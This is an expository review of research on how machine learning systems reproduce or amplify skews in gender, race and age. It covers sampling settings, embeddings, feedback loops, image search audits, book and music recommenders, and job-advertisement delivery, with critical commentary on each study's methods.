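Wang and Russakovsky's most damaging result came from adjusting the threshold for the label "man". The model had applied this label to 75.6% of the pictures, when the true figure was 71.2%. After they moved the threshold so that the two figures matched, average amplification for objects fell from 4.0 points to 0.1, lower than the 2.1 points that Zhao and colleagues had reached with a more elaborate method. Most of the measured amplification for objects therefore looks like a general shift towards men, in a collection where 87% of the object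 types were already skewed towards men. The measured amplification is weak evidence that the model exaggerated each stereotype separately.

There is still no settled way to measure how much a model amplifies bias. *DPA* (2024) points out that a model can pick up bias even from a dataset with equal numbers of women and men in each category. It found that, for such a dataset, no earlier measure could show both which way the influence ran and whether the bias had grown or shrunk.

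*Position* (2026), a call for more research on how training shapes models, cites 2022 experiments in which amplification occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing the model was supposed to label. This makes sense because a model that can't tell what someone is doing can still use the person's gender as a clue. According to the paper, developers can't get a chosen mix in the output just by putting that mix into the training data, and no current training method reliably produces that mix.

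### Sampling settings in text and image generators

A language model doesn't have to give the likeliest answer. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest words. With two options:

logit(output share) = logit(model's probability) / temperature

At a temperature of 1, an option with a probability of 70% comes up 70% of the time. At 0.5 it comes up 84.5% of the time, and close to 0 it comes up almost every time. Lowering the temperature produces pure exaggeration, with β equal to 1 divided by the temperature.

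Sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the model's own probabilities, but training may already have concentrated them on a few answers. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), chat models asked to draw at random from a stated mix kept giving the same answer, even though they could describe the mix correctly. The problem grew with each stage of training after the first. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, found that most of the convergence on the same answers appeared when developers trained models to imitate example replies. Other researchers attribute it to a later stage, when models learn from people's preferences between replies. People tend to prefer conventional replies even when the alternatives are equally correct, so training on their preferences would reward the most common answer.

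Amplification is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give answers that are too varied on some datasets. Evidence on groups of people is also mixed. When van der Linden and colleagues had language models invent workers, the models included too few women in male-dominated occupations and too many in female-dominated ones, as a preference for the likeliest answer would predict. But the models also under-represented White workers, who are the majority of the US workforce, and that preference can't explain this result.

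Image generators have similar settings. Stable Diffusion and other diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a setting called guidance pushes the picture further towards what the prompt describes, and so towards a typical example of it. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied such settings without retraining the models. In their tests on faces and coloured digits, weak guidance could make the pictures less skewed than the training data, and strong guidance made them more skewed. The number of steps also affected the skew. For portraits of lawyers from Stable Diffusion, the share that fitted the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. The same trained model can therefore amplify or reduce a skew depending on its settings, so an audit that leaves them out is incomplete.

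### Association in embeddings

An embedding can place a group close to the roles it has in the record. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding places every man at +1, every woman at −1, and each occupation at the average position of the people recorded in it. An occupation with 70% men then sits at 0.4, which is 0.6 from every man and 1.4 from every woman. A search for that occupation that ranked people only by distance would list all the men before the first woman.

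Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and gender affects only some of the distance, so it is more likely to produce a modest difference in average distance. A cut-off enlarges this difference just as it enlarges a gap in scores. Systems that fetch documents for a language model often rank them by distance.

Das, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, tested embeddings of people from 21 countries and regions. For each occupation, they removed the job from the data for half of the people who held it, built embeddings from the remaining facts, and trained a classifier to predict who had the job. They repeated this with four embedding methods. One of them, TransE, learns embeddings so that a person's embedding plus the embedding for "has occupation" is close to the embedding of that person's job.

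| Embedding method | Men's hidden jobs identified | Women's hidden jobs identified |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 90% | 86% |
| DistMult | 84% | 83% |
| CompGCN | 85% | 85% |
| GeKC | 90% | 81% |

These are averages over many occupations and places. If an editor used GeKC, the worst method, to fill in missing jobs for a group that was 30% women, about 28% of the correct additions would be for women. The effect of a single pass is small, but it could add up with repeated use.

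Individual occupations varied more. In France, Germany and Spain, the classifier identified engineers, doctors and professors more accurately if they were men, and volleyball players and bloggers more accurately if they were women. Das and colleagues call such occupations "male-biased" or "female-biased", but the terms refer to accuracy, not whether men or women lie closer to the job, so the study is only indirect evidence for the mechanism in the toy example. Some of the labels may also rest on very few people, since an occupation needed only two men and two women to qualify. In most places, the classifier also did better on young boxers and police officers than on old ones.

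Das and colleagues also grouped the 21 places by their pattern of biases. They report a clear division between the Global North and the Global South, but Spain and Russia fall on the northern side under three methods and on the southern side under the fourth, and two methods put New Zealand and South Korea in the same group as Egypt and Nigeria. The grouping uses the number of occupations with each type of bias instead of their share, so places with more occupations in Wikidata get larger totals. Part of the division may reflect how much Wikidata contains about each place.

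### Feedback from one round to the next

A system's output becomes part of the record in two ways. People can click only on what a system shows them, and many systems use those clicks to select what to show next. Generated pictures and text also end up on the web, where developers collect training data.

A calculation over a few rounds illustrates this. The record starts with 1,000 items, 30% of them from group B, and the system squares the odds, as in the example of pure exaggeration with a β of 2. Each round adds 500 items. In the closed version, all 500 have the same mix as the system's output. In the open version, 250 do, and the other 250 come from outside and are 30% group B.

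| Round | Closed: output share of B | Closed: record share afterwards | Open: output share of B | Open: record share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 25.2% | 15.5% | 27.6% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 24.9% |

In the closed version, B eventually disappears. In the open version, its share stops falling at about 17% of the record and 4% of the output. A system that showed the groups in proportion would keep every figure in the table at 30%, because feedback only repeats amplification that comes from another source.

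Taori and Hashimoto proved a more general version of this. Suppose each round adds m examples from people and k examples from the model, and one round of training adds at most δ to the skew, with δ not growing as the data grows. Then:

total amplification ≤ δ · (m + k) / m

The total effect is at most twice that of a single round if half of the new examples come from people, and at most five times if only a fifth do.

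In a picture collection that was 50% dogs, a classifier's share of "dog" labels rose by 0.3 percentage points over 90 rounds when models labelled half of the new pictures, and by 0.8 points when they labelled 80%. The results for gender were much worse. In the imSitu activities tested, women made up 60% to 80% of the people in each activity and 70% overall. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the share was 95% when models supplied half of the new labels and 97% when they supplied 80%. Activities that leaned male became more male at the same time. Most of the increase came from the first model, before any feedback. The limit was no help because it exceeded 100%.

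Sampling made feedback more stable in a text-generation test. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per passage, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when the software searched for the most likely passage.

### Feedback in recommender systems

*Oh, Behave!* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 rounds of music recommendation using the listening histories of about 12,000 people on Last.fm. In each round, the system offered every listener ten tracks, the simulation added one to the listener's history, and the system retrained. At the start, 18% of the music people heard came from their own country.

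The outcome depended on the algorithm. Under NeuMF, which uses a neural network to match listeners with tracks, the local share of recommendations ended at about 11%, which was 39.7% lower than in the original histories. A system that recommended the most popular tracks cut the local share by 47.5%. LightGCN and ItemKNN caused no significant change on average. But ItemKNN, which recommends tracks similar to those a person has already played, changed the mix of countries in individual listeners' histories the most.

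In another simulation, reported in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), women were a minority of the users. Under every algorithm tested, their profiles drifted further from their original tastes than men's did.

Both studies use simulated choices. The simulated listeners in Lesota and colleagues' study pick almost at random from the ten tracks and never look for music themselves, whereas a real listener in Finland can search for a Finnish band. That probably makes the simulated loop stronger than a real one. The simulations show that some algorithms can cause drift, but they don't measure how much drift has occurred on any music service.

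### Training on generated material

Developers have worried about this loop for years. Taori and Hashimoto cite researchers at Google who began watermarking machine translations because their system might otherwise learn from its own output.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) retrained a small language model on biographies it had written. They scored the gap between women and men in how often the model picked the right occupation for a human-written biography. When the model wrote its training biographies by completing the openings of human ones, the score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. It had already reached 15.8 after the first round. At that point the model's result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had barely changed, so a developer watching only MMLU would have missed the growing gap.

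When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5. By then the model's MMLU score had dropped from 42% to 25%, the score expected from random guessing on a test with four options per question. The gap seems to have narrowed because the model was getting worse for everyone. In a variant where each round started again from an earlier model, the gap still grew, but less steadily when the model completed human openings. These results come from one small model and one set of English biographies, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a large commercial model.

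Medical images gave a similar result. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports that men's share rose from 53% in real images to 70% after four generations of training on generated images. The range of ages also narrowed sharply, with most clustered around 60.

Other experiments found that bias did not grow consistently. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced more and more of the real pictures in two training collections with pictures from Stable Diffusion. Bias in models trained on the altered collections sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. The researchers suggest that blurry generated faces and existing bias in the original pictures may be among the reasons. The experiment tested only one round of generation and training, so it doesn't contradict the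 studies of several generations. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) did add generated pictures repeatedly, but used digits and everyday objects instead of people. It found that the change in bias depended on the dataset, the type of model and the quality of the generator.

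## Whom do search engines show?

Audits of working search engines often find that women make up a smaller share of the people in the results than of a stated reference population. The gap is usually a few percentage points, though some searches are far more skewed. Auditors can see the results but not the index they are drawn from, so they can compare the results with real-world populations much more easily than with the index.

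### Occupations on Google Images

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Kay, Matuszek and Munson compared Google's image results with US labour statistics. They downloaded the top 100 images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013, and three crowd workers labelled the people in each image. The researchers kept 45 occupations after dropping those with unsuitable pictures. "Hairdresser", for example, mostly returned hairdressers with their clients, and "dishwasher" returned machines.

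In the best-known result, women were 11% of the people shown in image search results for "CEO" but 27% of CEOs in the United States, according to *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington press release about the study. The gap was even wider among authors, where women were 25% of those pictured and 56% of those in the job. Women were over-represented among telemarketers, at 64% of those pictured and 50% of those in the job. For nearly half of the occupations, though, the share of women in the pictures was within five percentage points of their share in the job, and Kay, one of the researchers, said he was surprised at how good the results were.

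Later summaries can make the CEO result sound broader than it was. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) write that audits have shown that searches such as "CEO" return mostly white men. Kay and colleagues labelled gender but not race, so their audit can support only the part of that claim about gender.

Across all 45 occupations, they found a shift towards men. For an occupation in which half the workers are women, their model predicts that women will be 43.5% of the people pictured, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. (They round this to "about 45%".)

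Their evidence for exaggeration is weaker. They fitted two curves to the data and took the better fit of one as a sign of exaggeration, but the difference in fit fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Comparing the fits is also not a clean test, because the worse-fitting curve has the same form as the regression with α and β described earlier and can also represent exaggeration when β is above 1. If both effects are real, they add up in male-dominated occupations and roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones, which is the pattern Kay and colleagues describe.

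Crowd workers also rated the people pictured as more professional and competent when they matched an occupation's majority gender, and as more inappropriate when they didn't. Many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were models in skimpy costumes. Such pictures raise the share of women in the results, so that share alone can make women's representation look better than it is.

### What the results did to viewers' estimates

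Kay and colleagues also tested whether the mix of women and men in the results changes what viewers believe. Participants first estimated the percentage of women in various occupations, fairly accurately. Two weeks later, they saw eight images for the same occupation and estimated again. The researchers had re-ranked Google's results so that these images showed a chosen mix.

Participants' second estimates depended mostly on their first. The images accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, so a set with 75% women instead of 25% would raise the average estimate by about 3.5 points. This is a small effect from a single viewing. Because participants answered immediately afterwards, the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. In a later experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, some bias remained after three days, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

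### Later audits of occupations

Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) used machine vision to label the people in Google's image results for 105 jobs. Men were 60% of the people shown and 54% of the workers in those jobs. Women made up a smaller share of the people shown than of the workers for 57% of the jobs, and a larger share for 42%.

Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated the comparison with 2020 workforce figures and added race. Their results can go on the same scale as the earlier ones if we ask how much each engine's output changed a group's odds of appearing:

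| Audit | Group | Share of workers | Share of people shown | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, 2015 | Women | 50% | 43.5% | 0.77 |
| Pew Research Center, 2018 | Women | 46% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Metaxa and colleagues, 2021 | Women | 50% | 42% | 0.72 |
| Metaxa and colleagues, 2021 | People of colour | 22% | 16% | 0.68 |

The figures for women are similar across the three audits, even though the audits used different occupations and methods. Pew's row is an overall average, while the others are predictions for an occupation with the stated share. People of colour lost fewer percentage points than women did, but their odds fell further because they started from a smaller share.

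*Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) covers 96 occupations. White workers outnumbered Black workers in all of them, so the result for race could be either a shift or an exaggeration.

In Pew's data, Google's image results seem to make occupations look more mixed by gender than they are. HR Dive reports that one gender held at least 80% of the positions in 38% of the jobs, but only 21% of the image searches were that uneven. Part of this difference may come from labelling errors, which can make occupations look more balanced, as they can with names. Pictures that include clients, such as a nurse with a patient, would have the same effect. Kay and colleagues removed occupations where clients appeared in many of the pictures, which may be one reason their results differ. There is therefore better evidence that occupational searches shift towards men than for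 the common claim that Google exaggerates every stereotype.

Pew Research Center found that women appeared lower on the page than men in many of the searches. This made the gap in attention wider than the gap in how many women and men appeared.

Metaxa and colleagues also tested how the results affect viewers. They varied the proportions of women and people of colour in the pictures, then asked people what they thought of the occupation and whether they would belong in it. Both proportions affected the answers, as did the viewer's own race and gender. Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions in Pixels*, summarise the outcomes as changes in people's interest in the job, how inclusive they thought it was, and whether they expected to feel valued there. The experiment also replicated the effect of search results on estimates of how many women work in an occupation.

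### Did Google skew the results, or were the pictures already skewed?

None of these comparisons with the workforce can show whether the skew came from the web pages or from Google's ranking algorithm, and Kay and colleagues say they don't know.

*Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) examined Bing image results for four occupations, first across the whole web and then within Twitter, the New York Times, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. Price (2020) reports in *Occupational Gender Bias Prevalent In Online Images, Rutgers Study Finds* that images on these platforms tended to reinforce gender stereotypes. Newspaper editors, Wikipedia volunteers and stock photographers choose pictures for different reasons, so a similar skew across their sites would suggest that the available pictures are partly responsible. But Bing's ranking also determined which of each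 site's pictures appeared, so it could have contributed.

Users may contribute too. When Kay and colleagues asked people to pick one image to illustrate an occupation, they tended to pick someone of the occupation's majority gender, even after the researchers accounted for how professional each image looked. A search engine that learned from such choices would rank stereotypical pictures higher. This could plausibly amplify stereotypes, but the experiment didn't test whether Google's ranking works that way.

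### "Person" and "intelligent person"

Search results for occupations need a labour survey as a baseline, but results for "person" can simply be compared with the population, about half of which is women. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, 2021) reports that an early audit of Bing by Otterbacher and colleagues found more men than women in the results for "person". Gleason and colleagues report that men were over-represented for adjectives such as "competent" and "decisive", and women for adjectives associated with warmth.

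Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex in *Representativeness and face-ism*. They searched for "person" and "intelligent person", along with versions that specified a woman or a man, from three locations, with two browsers and at two times, which makes it less likely that a result comes from one odd session. According to Gleason and colleagues, men were over-represented in the results for "intelligent person" on Google, Yandex and Baidu. The audit also found "face-ism", in which photographs of men focus on the face and photographs of women show more of the body.

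An engine could produce these results without any rule about gender. In the count of LAION-400M described earlier, women were about 45% of the people labelled as either women or men, so an engine that drew at random from similar pictures would show more men than women. If captions call men intelligent more often than women, an engine that matches the query to captions would reproduce that imbalance. The audits show that the output under-represents women, but they don't measure how much of the skew the engines added.

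Whether search results skew towards white or non-white people depends on the query. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa examined pictures of artificial intelligence on six search engines and found mostly white figures. Pictures of robots have no correct racial mix, so this is evidence about portrayal, not under-representation. Gleason and colleagues describe another audit of the same six engines, which found that results for migrants over-represented non-white people and under-represented women.

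### Searches that people really make

Researchers chose all of the queries above, often because they expected a skew. Gleason and colleagues instead collected 54,070 different image searches made by 643 US residents in 2020. They removed searches that were for named people, already specified gender or race, or had sexual results. This left 1,481 open-ended searches for people, or about 3%. More than 30% of those were about fashion.

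The researchers ran the searches on Google and Bing in August 2022 and had crowd workers label the people in the top 15 images for 220 of the searches. They gave more weight to images in positions that attract more clicks, so the results reflect how much exposure people get as well as how many appear.

Both engines showed slightly more women than men, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. This null result is important because it covers a wider range of searches than the occupational audits, but it doesn't rule out skews in particular subjects. The estimate for sports was between 19% and 48% women, and for fashion between 46% and 83%. Neither differed significantly from the population after correction for multiple comparisons, but with at most 20 searches per subject, the study could have missed quite large gaps.

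Age showed a much clearer skew. Between 81% and 87% of the images showed people who looked 40 or younger, although nearly half of the US population is older than 40 (the median age is 38.9). The average age of the people shown was significantly below the US median in 11 of 15 subjects. These included children, where users want images of young people, but also fashion, sports and medicine. Gleason and colleagues note that controlled audits, such as those of occupations, had not yet studied age.

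The skin tone results are harder to interpret. On a scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), about two thirds of the images on each engine scored 3 or below. The researchers had no figures for the US population, so they compared the averages with the middle of the scale, 5.5. A representative sample of a mostly white country might also average below 5.5, so the study doesn't show how far the images depart from the population. The crowd workers also agreed much less about skin tone than about gender or age, and their labels varied with their own skin tone.

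Some users seem to work around the results. Black participants were about nine percentage points more likely than others to include the word "Black" in a search for people. Having to add a word to find pictures of people like oneself is extra work, even if the search then succeeds.

### Election candidates and professors

When users search for a person by name, they have already chosen the person, so the engine instead affects who else appears in the pictures and which pages come first.

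For *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025) searched for all 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal elections. They ran the searches three weeks and one week before the vote, using 240 automated browsers with Swiss internet addresses. Women were 42.5% of the candidates but 38.7% of the people in the images in the first round and 39.1% in the second. The researchers call this bias "rather small", and it is smaller than in the occupational audits. The odds that a person in the images was a woman were about 0.86 times the odds that a candidate was.

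If the pictures had shown only the candidates, women's share would have been 42.5%. Apart from any labelling errors, the gap must come largely from other people in the pictures, such as colleagues at campaign events or strangers with the same name. A search for a woman candidate returned about as many men as women on average. Parties choose whom to photograph together, and women on candidate lists with more women had slightly more women in their results. At least some of the gap was therefore probably already present in the available photographs.

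Text results differed too. Rohrbach and colleagues measured how prominent news sites were in the results for each candidate, giving the first result a weight of 1, the second a weight of ½, the third ⅓ and so on. News in first and third place out of three would score about 73%. Men scored 3.9 points higher than women in the first round and 2.7 points higher in the second. (One sentence in the paper's introduction states the reverse, but the abstract, results and discussion all agree that men had the advantage.)

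This may repeat a gap in the news itself. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a review of 70 studies in which women politicians received less media coverage than men, especially in proportional electoral systems. The audit did not compare each candidate's search results with the coverage available about them, so it cannot show whether search amplified that gap.

Candidates with more prominent news results received more votes, but the search results may not have caused this, because well-known candidates tend to attract both journalists and voters. The share of women in a candidate's images did not predict votes in either round.

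Urchs and colleagues audited searches for professors in Germany. By their standard, a fair search engine reflects the real distribution of women and men without adding to existing bias. They searched Google for each professor's name and university, and classified the first 100 results by type. They found no overt discrimination. Men had more links overall, and more of the women than the men had very few, but women's links did not rank systematically lower.

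The difference in links is weak evidence about Google, because the women and men sampled differed in field and type of university. The study included all 863 women professors of social work at Germany's universities of applied sciences, but only 50 men from the same group. These professors made up 73% of the women in the sample and 25% of the men. If people who teach social work at practice-oriented universities have fewer web pages than computer scientists at research universities, women would have fewer links on average even if Google treated everyone identically.

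In a second part of the study, Urchs and colleagues searched three publication databases for the keywords that 80 professors listed on their profiles. They found 48,541 publications, but only 44 matched the professors, too few to show whether the databases favoured men or women. They conclude that the systems fall short of the study's own standard, but the data are at least as consistent with an already uneven record as with a search engine that made it more uneven.

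### "Holocaust victim"

Some searches have no agreed reference population. In *Invisible in Search?*, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) searched Google Images for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 locations in local languages, and collected 4,381 results. They expected the results to show more women and children than men, because photographs and memorials have often focused on women and children as symbols of innocent suffering.

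The results contradicted the prediction. Women made up about 40% of the people shown and didn't reach half in any country, while people under 18 made up 14.4%. Most of the researchers' other predictions were also wrong. A country's number of Holocaust memorial sites did not predict whether its results showed people or scenes of atrocity. Its level of gender equality did not predict women's share of the pictures either, although earlier research had found such links for other searches.

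Makhortykh and colleagues describe the results as male-dominated, which is accurate for the pictures but doesn't establish that women victims were under-represented. The study gives no figure for women's share of the victims, and the researchers didn't check whether the people pictured were victims at all. Some may have been perpetrators, or politicians at memorial events, and both groups probably contain more men. The audit is better evidence against the simple theory that Google copies the imagery of memorials than it is for any particular amount of bias.

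The gender balance also varied with age, which an average would not show. Men outnumbered women except among people who looked younger than about 23, where women were the majority. This resembles the pattern in LAION-5B, where older women were scarce.

Location greatly affected what the pictures showed, but not the share of women. Every image in the Hebrew results from Israel contained people, compared with fewer than 60% in Sweden and Croatia. An audit from one country can therefore misrepresent what users elsewhere see.

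### What has changed since 2015?

Metaxa and colleagues compared their gender data with those of Kay and colleagues and found little improvement. For an occupation with 50% women, the estimated share of women in search results went from 43.5% to 42%, which is too small a difference to show that the results got worse. Gleason and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of women and men in 2022, but this isn't evidence of progress because they used different searches and there is no earlier measurement to compare with theirs.

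Google introduced the ten-point skin tone scale in 2022 and uses it to label data and test systems for fairness, according to Gleason and colleagues. The audits of Google don't show whether the scale changed whom its users see. Gleason and colleagues also describe an overhaul at Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, meant to diversify its search results and recommendations.

Outsiders could measure the effect of a known change only by repeating the same searches before and after it, and other changes could still affect the results. In the Swiss audit, the average number of images collected per candidate rose from 308 to 619 in 16 days, while women's share barely changed.

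Users may not notice when results change. Rezk and colleagues ran workshops in which 21 people examined search results from a copy of English Wikipedia. Participants trusted the more convincing of two ranking systems, checked its results less carefully, and did not detect manipulated rankings. They also asked to see the documents, the ranking model and its logic. An auditor would need the same information to tell a skew in the documents from one added by the search engine.

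## Whom do recommender systems, job advertisements and candidate rankings favour?

Recommender systems, job advertisements and candidate rankings can show some groups more than others even when nobody asks for a particular kind of person, though they don't always favour the same groups. A recommender system gets no query, an advertiser can ask to reach everyone, and a recruiter usually searches for skills. Book recommenders mostly reproduce readers' own habits. Facebook's delivery of job advertisements followed gender and racial stereotypes in tests published in 2019 and 2021. Language models that rank or screen résumés have favoured White names in some tests and Black names in others.

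### Books

Ekstrand and Kluver (2018), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, followed women's share of authors from a library catalogue, through readers' choices, to the lists that algorithms recommended. They took authors' genders from library records, which list only women and men. Women wrote 22.7% of the books in the Library of Congress catalogue whose author's gender was known. (It was unknown for nearly half of the catalogue, so the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 59%.)

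The algorithms all use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a reader will like from the behaviour of many readers. Item-based versions recommend books that appeal to the same people as the books a reader has already chosen. User-based versions look for readers with similar histories. ALS and BPR are forms of matrix factorisation, which reduces each reader and each book to a short list of numbers and matches the two. The table gives women's share of authors at each step when the algorithms looked only at which books people chose:

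| | Amazon | BookCrossing | GoodReads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different books that readers chose | 30.6% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| All choices, so popular books count more | 38.9% | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Average reader's history | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Item-based recommendations | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| User-based recommendations | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| ALS recommendations | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
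| BPR recommendations | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |

No algorithm reduced or enlarged the imbalance on all three sites. Compared with the average reader's history, the item-based algorithm raised women's share by more than four percentage points on BookCrossing and GoodReads but lowered it by about three on Amazon. Recommending the most popular books to everyone raised it by nine points on Amazon and lowered it slightly on the other two sites. With 1,000 readers sampled from each site, differences of about one point may be due to chance.

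When the algorithms also used readers' star ratings, women's share of recommendations fell in six of seven combinations of algorithm and site, by as much as nine percentage points on GoodReads. Their share was only 28.6% in an eighth combination, ALS on BookCrossing, but ALS failed to personalise at all in that test, recommending just 69 different books to 1,000 readers. Ekstrand and Kluver's discussion describes matrix factorisation as strongly biased towards men, although the table above shows no such bias.

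Averages also hide large differences between readers. Ekstrand and Kluver ran a regression like the one with α and β, but for individual readers instead of occupations. When the algorithms did not use star ratings, most slopes were above 0.5, so people who read more books by women were also recommended more of them. When the algorithms used the ratings, the slopes were lower, and a reader who had read equal numbers of books by women and men was recommended more books by men.

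Changing the mix reduced accuracy only slightly. For the algorithms that ignored star ratings, re-ranking the lists to balance women and men lowered accuracy by between 1.7% and 8%, measured by how high they placed a book the researchers had held back. Re-ranking to match each reader's own mix lowered it by at most 4.2%.

Data processing can change the baseline share of books by women before any algorithm runs. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Recommender Systems with Explicit Feedback* (2021) also used BookCrossing, but its processed version had 806 books by women and 829 by men, so women wrote 49% of the books instead of about 41%. The paper assigned gender from first names, dropped uncertain cases and ended up with only 376 readers.

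### Music

Listeners' existing preferences may contribute to gender imbalance in music recommendations, and *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) examines whether collaborative filtering makes it worse. In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed musicians, who wanted women to get more exposure. The researchers then tested a common collaborative filtering algorithm on two public datasets of listening histories and found that it tended to rank the first woman several positions below the first man.

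They also simulated a remedy over many rounds, in which the system moved men down the list by a fixed number of places. As the simulated listeners played more music by women, the algorithm learned to rank women higher even before the adjustment was applied. This is the feedback loop described earlier, in reverse. How well the remedy would work on a real service depends on whether listeners play what is at the top of the list.

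### How an advertisement for everyone can reach mostly men

When someone opens a page on Facebook, an automated auction decides which advertisement to show. The winner depends on what each advertiser bids and on the platform's estimate of how likely the person is to respond. Either factor can skew who sees an advertisement.

Suppose an employer offers 20 cents per click, and the platform expects 1.5% of both women and men to click. Each showing is then worth 0.3 cents to the platform. If rival advertisers offer 0.25 cents to reach a man and 0.35 cents to reach a woman, the job advertisement reaches only men, because women cost more to reach. Now suppose rivals offer 0.3 cents for everyone, but the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Each showing is then worth 0.4 cents for a man and 0.2 cents for a woman, so the advertisement again reaches only men, this time because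 of the predicted click rates.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, argue that price can explain why an advertisement reaches fewer women than men. They ran a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, aimed at all adults. Men saw it over 20% more often than women, and the gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 44. Yet women who saw it were more likely to click (0.167% against 0.131%). Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that retailers drive up the price because women make more of the purchases. In data from one retailer, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men to put something in their basket.

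The advertiser paid the same average price per click for women and men, about 12 cents. That fits the price explanation, since an advertiser with a fixed maximum bid loses the more expensive auctions. But the click rates don't rule out predicted relevance as an explanation. If Facebook showed the advertisement only to the women it predicted were most likely to respond, those women would click more than women in general. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price "suggestive rather than conclusive".

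The size of the skew also depends on the baseline. Women received about 44% of the advertisement's showings and made up about 41% of the people it reached. According to the paper, women held 44% of Facebook profiles worldwide but were 59% of active users. The advertisement was therefore barely skewed relative to profiles, but the gap was large relative to active users. Neither baseline is exact, because the campaign gave small countries far more weight than their populations would.

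Smaller tests in the United States found a skew in the same direction on other platforms. Where the platform reported a gender, women received 41% of the showings on Google's display network, 44% on Twitter and 14% on Instagram. Instagram was the only platform where men clicked more often than women, so predicted relevance may have added to the effect of price there.

Lambrecht and Tucker then tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for women and men. Facebook refused because its anti-discrimination rules bar job advertisements from excluding either gender.

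### Separating price from predicted relevance

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested both explanations on Facebook. To test price, they ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high budgets. Price therefore affects who sees an advertisement, at least when the advertiser spends little.

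To isolate the effect of relevance, the researchers ran different advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The advertisements all faced the same competition for the same people, so higher prices for women could not explain why one reached more women than another. The differences in audience were far larger than those caused by budget. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was over 90% men and over 70% White. The audience was 85% women for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

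Facebook didn't report race, so Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, with White voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They then inferred race from where people saw the advertisements. They could not classify the roughly 10% of deliveries that fell outside the chosen areas.

A further experiment suggests that the skew began with Facebook's predictions, before users had responded. Ali and colleagues made pictures with stereotypically male or female themes almost transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US users, the audience was 58% men for the "male" squares and 44% men for the "female" ones. Users could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so software must have classified the pictures.

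Both explanations are therefore right, but they predict different patterns. Price shifts ads away from women whatever the job, because low bids lose the competition for women's attention. Predicted relevance can exaggerate gender differences between jobs, steering ads for lumber jobs toward men and ads for cashier jobs toward women. A higher budget would help with the price effect but do little about the relevance effect.

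### Does relevance just mean qualifications?

A platform could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work, and US law allows employers to prefer applicants with qualifications the job requires. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addresses this objection by pairing jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of women and men. One pair is delivery driving for the pizza chain Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and for the grocery service Instacart, where over half are women.

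In February 2021, Facebook's audience for a Domino's job advertisement had a larger share of men than its audience for an Instacart one, as did Domino's existing workforce compared with Instacart's. The researchers found no significant difference on LinkedIn. They also tested pairs of software and sales jobs. Across the study, they found gender skew that qualifications could not justify on Facebook, but none on LinkedIn.

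The LinkedIn result doesn't prove that LinkedIn delivered the advertisements evenly. Some samples may have been too small to reveal a modest skew. With 340 showings each, the study's minimum, two advertisements would have to differ by about 7.5 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. LinkedIn had adopted fairness measures in some of its recommendation systems but, according to Imana and colleagues, had not publicly claimed to use any in advertising.

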